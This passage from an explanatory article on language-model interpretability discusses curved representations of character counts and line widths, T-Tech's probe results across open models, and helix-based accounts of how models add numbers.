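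| Compare count and width | The two curves line up at an offset | W_Q and W_K of the boundary heads | Substituting other numbers of remaining characters |
| Decide whether the next word fits | A plane separates the two cases | None for the plane | None for the plane |

The first three steps are well supported because the weights contain an operation that could produce the answer, and the interventions show that the model depends on the quantities involved. The curve alone would have been weak evidence, since PCA finds waves in any smooth sequence of averages. The last step is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the plane doesn't explain how the model handles words made of several tokens, and they did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

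They also turned to geometry late in their investigation. They began with probes and patching but made little progress, because they were looking for a single straight direction and did not yet distinguish the character count from the line width. They found the right quantities with a dictionary of 10 million sparse features, directions that are each active in only a small share of texts. Ten of these features respond to overlapping ranges of the character count.

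### The same curve in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count in models whose weights are public. It wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and fitted a linear probe for the count at each layer. These are some of the results:

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe R² | Variance of averages on PC1 to PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
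| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 family | 12.3% to 19.7% | 0.36 in the model tested | 78.8% in the model tested |

The stronger models' averages followed smooth curves like those in Claude. However, the probe's R² does not reliably show whether a model can do the task. The two Pythia models had almost the same R², but the larger one predicted far more line breaks correctly. In Gemma 3 4B, the best R² was 0.49, although models in that family predicted between 64% and 75% of the breaks.

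Because every line had the same maximum width, the number of characters so far and the number remaining always added up to 150. A probe for one is therefore also a probe for the other, and we can't tell which of the two steps in Claude's algorithm the open models' curves correspond to. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the width.

T-Tech also fitted a rotation to the first two components and found a period of about 155 in the stronger models, close to the length of a line. This is weak evidence for a clock-like code, because any smooth sequence that PCA bends into an arch goes most of the way around the centre. A random walk turns through about 233 degrees, and the averages in Llama 3.1 8B turn through roughly 290. T-Tech did not change the models' embeddings or examine their attention weights. Its results make it likely that similar curves are common in language models,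 but they don't show whether those models also compare counts by rotating them.

### The helix account of addition

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes a similar claim about ordinary sums. According to the paper, the embeddings of numbers lie on a helix, which combines a straight component for size with circles of several periods, and the model adds numbers with a version of the Clock. The straight component and the circles correct each other. When the model adds 27 and 48, the straight component only has to give an answer within 4 of 75, because a circle with ten positions can supply the last digit, 5.

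Gurnee and colleagues say the helix allows addition by matrix multiplication. For a fixed number b, one matrix can rotate each circle by b steps while the straight component shifts by b, which turns the code for a into the code for a + b. But b changes from one problem to the next, so the network must make the rotation depend on b. It could multiply coordinates, as in the Clock, or average the two vectors and take absolute values, as in the Pizza. It could also use the circles only to identify the last digits and then look up the answer in a learned table. The numbers would lie on the same helix in all three cases.

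Two earlier results also count against assuming that a helix explains addition. OLMo 2 32B adds accurately without clear waves in its input embeddings, and Fu and colleagues' LSTM had periodic peaks that a linear probe couldn't use.

A good test would compare sums with the same answer, such as 27 + 42 and 34 + 35. The last digits 7 and 2 are opposite each other on the ten-position circle, whereas 4 and 5 are neighbours. If the researcher removes the other circles, the Pizza should give no useful score for the last digit of 27 + 42 but a clear one for 34 + 35. The Clock should score both sums equally well. There is no particular reason to expect a lookup table to fail when the digits are five apart, so distinguishing it from the Clock would require examining the neurons that combine the two numbers.
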